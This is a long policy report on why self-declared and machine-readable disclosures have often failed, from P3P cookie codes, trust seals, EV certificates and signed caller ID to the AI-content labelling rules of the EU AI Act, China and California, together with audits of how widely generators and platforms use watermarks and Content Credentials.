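P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, was a W3C format for writing a website's privacy policy in code. Under the 2002 standard, a site could publish both a full policy and a compact one. The compact policy was a line of short codes that the site's server sent with each cookie (a small piece of data that lets a site recognize a returning browser). For example, `NID` meant that the site kept nothing that could identify the visitor, and `TEL` meant that it used people's data for telemarketing. W3C told sites to make these statements in good faith, but browsers could not check them.

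Microsoft gave sites a strong reason to send the codes. Versions 6 to 8 of its browser, Internet Explorer, used them to decide which cookies to accept. Few people changed the default setting, which treated cookies from third parties, such as advertising companies, like this:

| What the third party sent | What Internet Explorer did |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Blocked the cookie |
| An honest policy of collecting personal data without offering a choice | Blocked the cookie |
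| An honest policy of offering a choice | Accepted the cookie |
| `AMZN`, which is not a P3P code | Accepted the cookie |

The nonsense in the last row worked because Internet Explorer looked only for combinations of codes that described bad practices. It ignored codes it didn't recognize and never checked whether the required ones were there. It therefore blocked cookies from advertisers that admitted to tracking people but accepted them from advertisers that sent gibberish.

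In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) checked compact policies from 33,139 websites for errors that software could detect, such as invalid, missing or contradictory codes. They found errors in 34% of the policies, and Internet Explorer's default setting let 98% of the faulty ones through. Amazon's entire policy was `AMZN`, and Facebook's had been `HONK` in 2009.

Some errors were innocent, such as web administrators mixing up letters. Six domains, some of which hosted thousands of sites, accounted for 40% of the faulty policies. But many sites had copied a line written to get past the filter. Microsoft's own support pages recommended an invalid policy, `CAO PSA OUR`, to fix a cookie problem, and it appeared 2,756 times.

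A blog post recommended another line that would help a cookie "survive any privacy setting". The line appeared 4,360 times and contained no detectable errors, so the 34% doesn't include it. Leon and colleagues manually checked 30 of the sites that used it. They found no readable privacy policy at half of them, and none of the policies at the other half properly matched the code, so the true share of misleading policies was probably well above a third.

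Making false statements in a machine-readable P3P policy was legally risky, at least in theory. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that these policies were binding. In January of that year, someone proposed adding an extra code to get through the filter while disclaiming the policy, which Cranor (2002) summarized as "just kidding". Cranor warned that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would probably consider this deceptive. But by 2010 the FTC had brought no cases over a machine-readable policy.

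The lack of incentives that Fabien Gandon blamed at W3C's March meeting could explain why P3P's full policies failed. The standard required them, but only 21% of the sites with compact policies had published one. Sites had plenty of incentive to send compact policies, but Internet Explorer rewarded them whether or not the policies were true. A platform would repeat the mistake if it hid every picture without an AI disclosure and accepted any value in the field, because the easiest response would be to put `mode=none` on everything.

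Rejecting malformed disclosures would help only a little. Leon and colleagues expected sites to correct their errors if Internet Explorer checked for them, but thought that errors that software can't easily detect might then become more common.

### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple and Google later made a similar disclosure compulsory. Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to fill in a privacy label that lists the data their app collects, and Google introduced its own version in 2022. The stores can reject an app if its developer doesn't fill in the form, which solves the problem of getting developers to disclose, but the answers still come from the developers themselves.

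In 2022, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared the privacy labels of iPhone apps with the apps' code and network traffic. Many apps labeled as collecting no data contained tracking code and contacted tracking companies as soon as someone opened them.

Some of those developers may not have known, because apps often include advertising or analytics code from other companies. Similarly, a newspaper that buys an illustration from an agency can truthfully say that its own staff didn't use AI, but it may have to guess about the illustrator. If a compulsory form has no option for "unknown", the newspaper has to state that guess as fact.

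### A seal that attracted the wrong sites

Another approach was to have an outside organization vouch for the site. TRUSTe, the best-known example, charged websites a fee to certify their privacy practices and let them display its seal, often on the pages where people registered or paid.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 popular websites and found that 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

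The likely explanation is adverse selection, which means that the people most eager to get something are the ones you would least want to have it. A famous shop gains little from a seal, because its customers trust it already. A site that lives off spam has more to gain, provided that the seal is easy to get. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the condition for a seal to be good news:

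P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A trust seal helps visitors identify trustworthy sites only if those sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Suppose 10% of 900 trustworthy sites and 30% of 100 untrustworthy sites have a seal. Then 90 trustworthy sites and 30 untrustworthy ones display it, so a site with the seal has a 25% chance of being untrustworthy, compared with about 8% for a site without it.

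A strict certifier could prevent this by turning bad sites away. But TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified, and Edelman cites a report that it had revoked only two certifications in ten years. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. A test email address given to one member, Maxmoolah, which offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails a week.

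TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every applicant that passed had to change something before it was certified. SiteAdvisor also tested sites against different standards from TRUSTe's, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. That difference is a reasonable defence of TRUSTe's accuracy, but it doesn't help visitors who took the seal as a sign of general honesty.

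Other evidence also suggests that TRUSTe's checks were lax. Leon and colleagues found errors in 34% of its members' compact policies, the same rate as in their whole sample. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe also skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

If visitors had known all this, they would have ignored the seal, and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some people learn slowly, so later, worse members can benefit from the reputation that the first members built. A "human-made" badge for articles could have the same problem, because content farms would need it more than respected newspapers do. This isn't inevitable, since Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did provide some useful information.

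### The company name in the address bar

Extended-validation (EV) certificates involved much more checking. To get an ordinary web certificate, a site only has to show that it controls its address. For an EV certificate, the issuer also verifies the legal identity of the company behind the site, which can take weeks and costs more. Browsers used to display that legal name beside the web address. A fake PayPal page could copy the logo and layout, but it wasn't supposed to be able to show "PayPal, Inc." in the address bar.

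The system had some weaknesses. One researcher got a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and another registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the well-known payments company. Real company names could also confuse visitors. People who went to mint.com, for instance, saw "Intuit Inc."

Still, criminals rarely used EV certificates. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University found that they made up 0.4% of the certificates on phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, and 7% of those on harmless sites. The name in the address bar was therefore a fairly good sign that a site was genuine, for people who looked at it.

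*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether users relied on the company name shown in Chrome. The Google researchers hid the name from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who could still see it. Users who relied on the name should have become more reluctant to enter a password or card number when it disappeared.

The two groups behaved almost identically. People in both submitted forms on about 43.5% of page visits, were equally willing to let Chrome fill in their card details, and spent about as long on each page. People who could see the name were more likely to click on it, which opened a box of information about the site, but they rarely did anything in the box and may have clicked by accident. Among the 20 most popular sites with EV certificates, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits after correction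 for the number of tests.

The experiment hid the name on genuine sites, so people may have had other good reasons to trust what they saw. In a separate survey that partly addressed this problem, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a PayPal or HSBC login page, in some cases with the wrong country beside the company's name, such as Russia or Brazil. At most 8% of any group mentioned the wrong country, and one person who noticed that PayPal was listed as Mexican still decided that "it seems legit". The wrong country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in.

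Chrome and Firefox soon stopped showing the company's name in the address bar. The security researcher Troy Hunt quotes Google's announcement that Chrome 77 would move the name into the box that opens when a user clicks the padlock. Hofmann (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, announced a similar change for Firefox 70.

A badge for Content Credentials could fail for the same reason. It protects a reader from an unsigned fake only if the reader notices that the badge isn't there, and people are bad at noticing when something is missing. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers interrupt people with a warning when something looks wrong. In the slides for their talk, they compared a car's "check engine" light with an imaginary "engine OK" light. A driver will probably see the first light come on, but could drive for weeks without realizing that the second had gone out.

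### Encryption that nobody had to understand

HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. It stops anyone in between from reading or altering a page, and its certificate shows that the browser has reached the address it requested. In 2015 a minority of the pages people loaded used HTTPS, but by 2020 a large majority did.

Part of the reason is that certificates became free and automatic. Site owners once had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free ones to the public in late 2015. A program on the web server requests the certificate and proves that it controls the address, for example by putting a particular file on the site. It then installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. Many hosting companies set this up for all their customers,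 probably without some of them knowing.

Browser makers also put pressure on sites that didn't use encryption. Chrome first stopped unencrypted pages from asking for a visitor's location. Then in 2018 it started marking every unencrypted page "Not secure" and dropped the word "Secure" from encrypted ones. Shop owners who didn't care about cryptography now had a reason to switch, because their customers could see the warning.

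The browser protects visitors without requiring them to do anything or know what a certificate is. It checks the certificate and encrypts the connection before the page appears, and if the check fails, it shows a warning in place of the page. EV certificates, by contrast, relied on visitors to read the displayed name and think about it.

Many people wrongly assume the padlock means a site is honest. Encryption still protects them from eavesdroppers, but not from the site itself. Criminals can get free certificates as easily as anyone else. In the Aachen study, Let's Encrypt had issued 34% of the certificates on phishing sites and 17% of those on harmless ones.

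Signing files could become as automatic as encrypting web connections with HTTPS. A camera or an image generator can sign every file without its user knowing, as long as the certificate is cheap and the software handles it. Making use of the signatures is harder, because a program that checks a manifest must also explain the result to someone, while a browser only has to encrypt the connection.

Chrome began to warn about all unencrypted pages only after most of the pages people visited were encrypted. If a platform put a warning on every unsigned picture today, the warning would be nearly everywhere, and people would soon stop noticing it.

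### Signed phone calls

The closest precedent for C2PA is STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for signing caller ID. Scammers often make a call appear to come from someone else's number. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that puts a call onto the network signs the number and adds a grade showing how much it knows about the caller. The company receiving the call checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or mark it as spam. As with C2PA, signers get their certificates from approved issuers.

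The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates US phone companies, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains the grades. The robocall rates below come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells robocall-blocking software, and its figures cover calls its customers received.

| Grade | What the signing company is asserting | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
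|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to use the number | 3.8% |
| C | It can't vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

A call with an A is less likely to be a robocall, but calls with an A are also about four times as common as calls with a C. On TransNexus's figures, 1,000 incoming calls would include about five robocalls with an A, two with a B and six with a C. A phone company that trusted every A would therefore let through more than a third of the signed robocalls.

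The problem is worse among illegal calls, 48% of which received an A, according to an industry filing that the FCC quotes. In August 2026, the ten signers with the highest proportions of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

Many of these grades must be false. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. Each A meant that a phone company had used a valid signature to vouch, wrongly, for a scammer's right to use the number.

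In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 spoofed calls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The signed record for each call therefore contained a self-declared claim, as a C2PA manifest can.

Phone companies have little reason to grade calls strictly, because they earn money from the calls they carry and a lower grade makes a call more likely to be blocked. The technical standard also lets each company decide what counts as a right to use a number, so a careless company can claim to be following the rules.

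Companies also face little threat of punishment. The FCC reported in May 2026 that the body in charge of signing rights had permanently revoked them on its own initiative only from companies that hadn't paid their fees or reported their revenue. The body had revoked others after the FCC took action, and it said other companies had corrected their grading after complaints. As far as the FCC knew, the body had not suspended or removed any certificate issuer.

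Calls can also lose their signatures on the way, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks. If a call passes through older equipment, its signature disappears, much as a picture loses its metadata when a platform strips it. The share of calls that arrived signed rose from 44.4% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* to 54.8% in August 2026. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025) raises the suspicion that some companies deliberately send calls through older equipment to hide that they signed them.

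If that is right, those companies are worried that a signature shows who let a call onto the network, which is the most useful part of the system. One analysis submitted to the FCC traced 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 phone companies. A regulator could achieve a lot by acting against so few companies, even if the grades remained unreliable.

The FCC proposed stricter rules in May 2026. It would define the three grades in its regulations and specify the evidence a company needs before giving an A. The body that controls signing rights would have to vet companies before letting them sign, and investigate reports of misuse even without a formal complaint. The FCC also asked whether ten business days would be the right time limit for acting on evidence of misuse, since a bad company can send many calls in that time.

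In November the FCC adopted rules on who can get American phone numbers directly. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that internet phone companies will first need new national-security certifications. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, adds that the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access. These rules may keep some bad companies from getting numbers, but they don't change what a phone company has to check before it gives a call an A.

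## What do the EU AI Act and other laws require?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply generative AI to add a mark that software can read, and organizations that use it to add a label that people can see. The visible label is self-declared, whereas many of the largest AI companies have agreed to use signed metadata and a watermark for the machine-readable mark.

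### Marks from providers, labels from deployers

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Providers must mark the images, audio, video and text that their systems generate or manipulate. They must also make this content detectable as AI-generated or manipulated, so a mark that only the provider can check for is not enough.

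Article 50(4) applies to deployers, which are people and organizations using an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency. They have to disclose AI use in two kinds of content:

- **Deepfakes**, which are images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, that closely resemble an existing person, thing, place or event, and that someone could wrongly take to be real or true.
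- **Text that informs the public on matters of public interest**, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A provider's mark does not fulfil the deployer's duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people must be able to perceive the label without using special tools or taking any action. A newspaper that publishes a deepfake with a valid C2PA manifest but no visible label has therefore broken the law. A plain self-declared label beside the picture can be enough to comply.

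The EU offers a free icon for these labels, based on the letters "AI". Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes three versions: a basic one, one for content that is entirely AI-generated, and one for human-made content that AI has modified. In user testing, the basic icon worked better when a word such as "modified" appeared with it. As with the "cr" badge, anyone can paste the icon onto a picture, including a real photograph they want people to doubt.

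### Who doesn't have to label

Article 50 probably did not require anyone to put a visible label on the fake picture of Friedrich Merz and Jeffrey Epstein. It was circulating in July, and deepfakes generated before 2 August need no label. But the same picture could easily go unlabelled if someone made it today:

- **Its maker** is exempt if they are a private individual acting in a purely personal capacity. One of the European Commission's examples of exempt use is people generating deepfakes that spread on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such posts would not be exempt.
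- **An account that reposts it** is not a deployer, because it did not use the AI system.
- **The platform** is not a deployer either if it only distributes other people's content. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms to preserve marks and help users detect AI content, but the AI Act does not oblige them to. Very large platforms must separately reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, and prominent labels on deepfakes are one of the measures they may choose.

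This leaves the provider's mark, which is invisible to anyone who doesn't look for it.

The newspaper with the bridge story is a deployer, so it has more obligations. The Commission gives an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision as an example of text that needs a label. The newspaper can leave the label off if an editor examines the substance of the summary and at least checks the facts. A spell-check or a quick approval doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The newspaper must also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility.

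An unlabelled AI summary could be lawful or unlawful depending on whether the editor checked the facts, and readers can't tell that from the page.

There is no such exemption for pictures. If the newspaper illustrates the story with a realistic AI image of the cracked bridge, it must label the image even if its editors approve it. This applies even if the bridge is invented, because the Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A cartoon would not need a label, nor would an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which is the Commission's own example. The rule is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Filmmakers who digitally de-age an actor must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the film.

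Providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing or of changes that don't alter the substance. The Commission's examples of exempt changes include grammar correction, translation, red-eye removal and blurring faces. Providers must mark summaries, rewrites that change a text's style and structure, and photographs whose meaning is changed by adding a person. If Ro Khanna's account of his football photograph is right, EU law would probably not have required the watermark that caused the confusion.

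The marking duty also excludes single words, captions, alt text and source code, so the W3C group's difficulty with labelling alt text matters little here. Some technical documents that never leave a company are exempt as well. Both duties have exceptions for AI that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime.

### Any technique, or these two?

Two documents explain how a provider should mark its content, and they differ in how much choice they leave the provider. The Guidelines, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, interpret the Act but are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code of Practice, published in June, is a set of voluntary commitments that six independent experts drafted. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since judged it adequate for demonstrating compliance.

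The Act itself sets four requirements for marks and the tools that detect them, as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission interprets them roughly as follows:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the tool to tell the provider's AI content from other content |
| Reliable | The tool gives accurate results on unaltered content of many kinds |
| Robust | It still works after ordinary changes, such as compression, and deliberate attacks |
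| Interoperable | Marks and tools work across different companies' systems |

Under the Guidelines, a provider may use any technique or combination of techniques that meets all four requirements. Signed provenance is one option, and a provider that chooses it doesn't have to record the content's full history. A provider can consider costs when judging whether a technique is feasible, but it can't call one infeasible just because its own budget is small.

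Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), companies that sign the provider section commit to using both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. The code calls for both because no single technique currently meets all four of the AI Act's requirements. Signed metadata is easy to strip, and usually only the company's own detector can find its watermark.

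The Code does not name C2PA, though IPTC concludes that no other technology fits the Code's description of signed metadata. IPTC also thinks no current solution fully meets all four of the Act's requirements, which may be why the Code has companies work towards some of them in stages.

Both documents allow a weaker mark, metadata alone, when the AI is part of a physical product that prevents people from exporting what it generates. The Commission's example is a car's navigation system.

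Providers are free not to sign the Code, but those that don't have to show that their own methods comply. The Commission suggests that they compare each of their measures with the Code's, and they should expect more requests for information than signatories. A company that wanted to use a single technique would have to argue that it works about as well as the two together, and signatories can make the same argument. The Guidelines let providers choose their own methods, but doing so brings extra work and some legal risk. Even for signatories, the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

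Signatories also have to provide a free detection tool, although small providers may charge some heavy users. According to IPTC, fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to each company's tool in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They could agree on a common way to send queries to the right detector, build a shared detector, or put a public "signpost" in the content that software can read to find the right detector.

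### An image, a chatbot's answer and a PDF

Would an unsigned HTML attribute or metadata field be enough to meet the marking duty? For most content the answer is no, but the reasons depend on the format:

| AI output | What the Code requires | Is an unsigned field enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Signed metadata and a watermark | No |
| Chatbot answer of more than 200 tokens | A watermark | No |
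| Chatbot answer of fewer than 200 tokens | No mark | Signatories don't need one; the position of other providers is unclear |
| PDF | Signed metadata, and a watermark unless the text is very short | No |

**An image generator's provider** that has signed the Code has to use both layers. If it only wrote `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` in the IPTC field, software everywhere could read the value, but a screenshot would lose it and anyone could change it, so the label would fall well short of "robust". A provider outside the Code could argue that adding a strong watermark makes up for these weaknesses and that the two together meet the Act's requirements. This is plausible, but the provider would have to explain why it hadn't signed the metadata when a free standard for doing so exists.

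An HTML attribute is even less suitable for an image, because it isn't saved with the image and the image generator usually doesn't control the page.

Open-source generators are covered too. Because software running on a user's own computer may be unable to keep a signing key secret, the Code relaxes its rules on protecting keys in that case. It does not explain how software that checks signatures should treat those made with a key anyone can copy.

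**A chatbot's plain text** has no file to put metadata in. The Code calls this free-form text and requires only a watermark, and only when the text is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). It treats free-form text as unable to hold metadata, even though C2PA has a method of hiding a manifest among the characters of a text.

The 200-token limit exists because a text watermark is a statistical pattern, which short texts are more likely to match by chance. Suppose that at each step the software secretly divides the possible tokens into two halves and nudges the model towards one of them, so that 60% of the tokens come from the favoured half, compared with about 50% in ordinary text. An answer of 200 tokens would then have about 120 from the favoured half, which ordinary text would reach by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. An answer of 50 tokens would have about 30, which ordinary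 text would reach about one time in ten. A detector with that threshold would wrongly flag about one human-written text in ten, too many for it to be useful.

Even above the limit, the detector's results are less dependable for text than for pictures, so companies may restrict it to experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. Ordinary readers may then have no way to check a chatbot's text.

Signatories of the Code don't have to mark text shorter than 200 tokens. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, Guidelines and Code, points out that a detector then has nothing to find. The Guidelines exempt only "a short sequence", such as single words and captions, so the Act seems to cover a 100-word answer, but the Code provides no way to mark it. A chatbot's website could easily add the HTML attribute `ai-disclosure="ai-generated"` to every answer, and other software on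 the page could read it. The attribute would be lost when someone copied the text into an email, so it would not be robust, but it would be better than no mark.

**A PDF** can hold metadata, so an AI system that exports one has to sign the metadata and watermark the text. An unsigned field has the same weakness as in an image, since anyone with a PDF editor can delete it. But if a user copies a chatbot's answer into a word processor and saves it as a PDF, the provider can't sign the file, and at most the text's watermark will remain.

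Web pages are harder to classify. The Code's glossary gives HTML files, like PDFs, as an example of text in a container, but gives text shown on a website as an example of free-form text, and almost every web page is both. The sensible reading is probably that an AI system has to sign an HTML file it exports but not an answer it displays in a browser, though the Code is unclear on this.

The newspaper's `ai-disclosure` attribute doesn't meet either duty. The company that made the AI system must do the marking, and the newspaper must show readers a label, which the attribute doesn't do. The newspaper could still generate the visible label from the attribute automatically, so that the two always match.

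### Deadlines, fines and signatories

New AI systems had to comply from 2 August 2026. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, reports that an amendment called the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. That grace period ended three days before this was written. Deployers had no grace period and have had to label deepfakes and public-interest text since August. Text written by AI before August needs a label if the deployer publishes it later.

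The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Authorities can also set a smaller fine for a company that has tried to follow the Code.

The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. Most of the best-known AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, have signed the provider section. About half of the July signatories were small and new companies.

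The deployers are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. The total somewhat overstates how broad support is, because seven offices of the advertising agency McCann signed separately, as did seven offices of Universal Media. It is also tiny compared with the number of businesses that use generative AI in Europe. The provider section matters more, because a few companies generate a large share of AI content and each can mark all of its output automatically.

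### China makes platforms check

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, 11 months before the EU's rules. They also combine visible labels with machine-readable marks, but the required mark is an unsigned metadata field. A national standard sets its format, which in simplified form is:

```
AIGC: {
  Label:            1
  ContentProducer:  (the provider's name or code)
  ProduceID:        (a number for this item)
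}
```

The standard reserves space for data that protects the field against tampering, such as a signature, but providers don't have to use it. The measures also encourage watermarks without requiring them.

The biggest difference from the EU is that Chinese platforms have to read the field when someone uploads a file. What they find determines the label that users see:

| What the platform finds | How it labels the post |
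|---|---|
| The metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects signs of AI | Suspected to be AI-generated |

Platforms must also add their own details to the metadata and give users a way to declare AI content. Users must make that declaration and, unlike in the EU, private individuals are not exempt. A provider may give a user a file without a visible label only after explaining the user's responsibilities, and must then keep records for at least six months. The measures forbid maliciously deleting, forging or hiding labels.

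A Chinese user can still delete the metadata field before uploading a picture, and the field is much easier to forge than a C2PA signature. But because every platform must read the field, it may inform more people than C2PA signatures, which platforms are free to ignore. If the Merz picture had been subject to these rules and its metadata had survived, the platform would have had to label it the day someone posted it, two months before the fact-check.

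### California adds platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It covers images, audio and video, but not text, from providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must include a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool.

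Users must have the option of adding a visible label, but they don't have to use it, so California has no equivalent of the EU's duty on deployers. The Act calls the visible label a "manifest disclosure", which is unrelated to C2PA's manifests. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

From 1 January 2027, the law will also require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, tell users when it is available and let them inspect it. Platforms must not knowingly remove this data where keeping it is technically feasible. C2PA records would almost certainly qualify, but a company's private watermark may not. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to offer signed or similar records of where a picture came from, and turn this feature on by default.

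These later duties address the weakness of Article 50, which lets platforms discard the signatures that providers add to files. They also bring California closer to giving photographers a way to prove that their pictures are real, which neither the EU nor China requires.

### India and South Korea

India's internet rules, amended in February 2026, require services that let people create synthetic content to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata or a similar identifier. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. The required check goes further than the upload forms on YouTube or TikTok, but requiring it doesn't ensure that reliable detectors exist. An October 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the final version dropped the fixed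 size.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer AI products and services to tell users that a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces. These duties don't apply to people who only use the products and services. A machine-readable mark can be enough for ordinary content if the company also tells the user about it, but realistic deepfakes need a notice that people can clearly recognize. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

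### Too complex, and too many labels?

Companies object that all these rules are hard to follow. In the EU alone, a provider has to consult a binding law, non-binding Guidelines and a voluntary Code. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that it adds no obligations to the Act and makes compliance more predictable.

The details of the law can confuse specialists, and a small business without lawyers is unlikely to understand them better. Orrick's comparison lists converting a black-and-white picture to colour as exempt in one row, and black-and-white conversion as not exempt in the next. The final Guidelines exempt black-and-white conversion.

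Labels made for different countries can conflict. A generator could write China's metadata field and then sign the file with C2PA for Europe, and both marks would work. But Chinese law requires platforms to add their own details to the metadata, which changes the file so that the C2PA hash no longer matches. A platform could avoid this by signing a new manifest, but Chinese law doesn't require it to.

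The other objection is that people will stop noticing labels if they see too many. The European Commission justifies requiring labels as a way to reduce deception, impersonation and fraud, and to help people make informed decisions. The exemptions for minor edits and reviewed text should prevent many unhelpful labels. Bontcheva and colleagues add that a label is only meant to tell people what role AI played, not whether the content is trustworthy.

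The risk of overload is greater for pictures, because the Commission's definition of a deepfake covers a lot of advertising, including AI images that make a product look better than it really is. Certifico gives the example of an estate agent who uses AI to add furniture to photographs of an empty flat, which calls for the "modified" icon. Advertisers have good reasons to comply, since they are easy to identify and have money to lose. Many of the labels that Europeans see could therefore be on advertisements, while the law does not require a label on a private person's fake photograph of a politician.

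## How many creators and platforms actually disclose?

Most AI-generated pictures and videos on social media probably still have no label when people see them. Even when a tester posted files from three of the largest AI companies in March 2026, the best two platforms labelled only 67% of them, and the worst labelled 14%.

A label that depends on a machine-readable mark can fail at three stages. The generator may not mark the file, uploading may remove the mark, or the platform may detect the mark but not show a label.

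### Which generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, watermarks and C2PA records, and read each company's documentation and any public code.

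They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%, and five of those marked only some pictures. Only five systems used C2PA: ChatGPT, Adobe Firefly, Runway, Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. Another seven wrote unsigned metadata. Eight used a watermark, including Google's Gemini, which also wrote metadata.

Companies that ran their own models did much better than the rest:

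| Kind of system | Systems with a mark |
|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own product | 8 of 10 |
| An app that reaches another company's model over the internet | 6 of 15 |
| A model or app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 2 of 10 |
| An app that offers someone else's model under its own brand | 3 of 15 |

Many of the smaller apps use models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies provide a watermark with some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues often couldn't find it in the apps' pictures.

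The 38% is a share of systems, so ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure phone app. The share of AI pictures with a mark was probably higher, because the biggest companies were the most likely to add one. But anyone who wanted an unmarked picture could use one of the 31 systems that didn't add a mark.

Visible labels were rarer. Four systems always added one, and another five let users turn it off or removed it for paying customers. The audit therefore gives the share with visible labels as 8% or 18%, depending on whether those five are counted. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites the 18% as the share that used C2PA-style labelling. The correct figure for C2PA is 10%.

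This audit predates the EU's marking duty by more than a year. The newer evidence is mostly about detectors. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organization WITNESS tested 13 companies large enough to fall under California's law. Seven seemed to have no public detector of their own. Only one of the others had a detector that recognized every picture from its own generator.

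A failed test could mean that the generator hadn't marked the picture or that the detector didn't find the mark, so these results don't give a new marking rate. Some generators were also probably still in the EU's grace period for older systems.

### Marked text that nobody outside can check

Text watermarking has spread quickly. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and that Anthropic says it watermarks all text from Claude models released after 2 August 2026. Claude users can't turn the watermark off.

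The researchers could not confirm how well either watermark works because no public tool could test the deployed systems. Instead, they tested the open-source version of Google's method on two publicly downloadable models. Detection was little better than chance for computer code, where often only one next word makes sense.

Anthropic has promised a public way to check text for its watermark. But Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that on 2 December the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson was still "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public. Without such tools, readers would be no better informed even if a company marked every answer its chatbot gave.

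### What an upload destroys

The clearest test of whether platforms strip Content Credentials is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI and disclosed the use of generative AI. They then posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings.

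None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. One video is a small sample, but platforms process uploads automatically, so other videos in the same format probably lost their credentials too.

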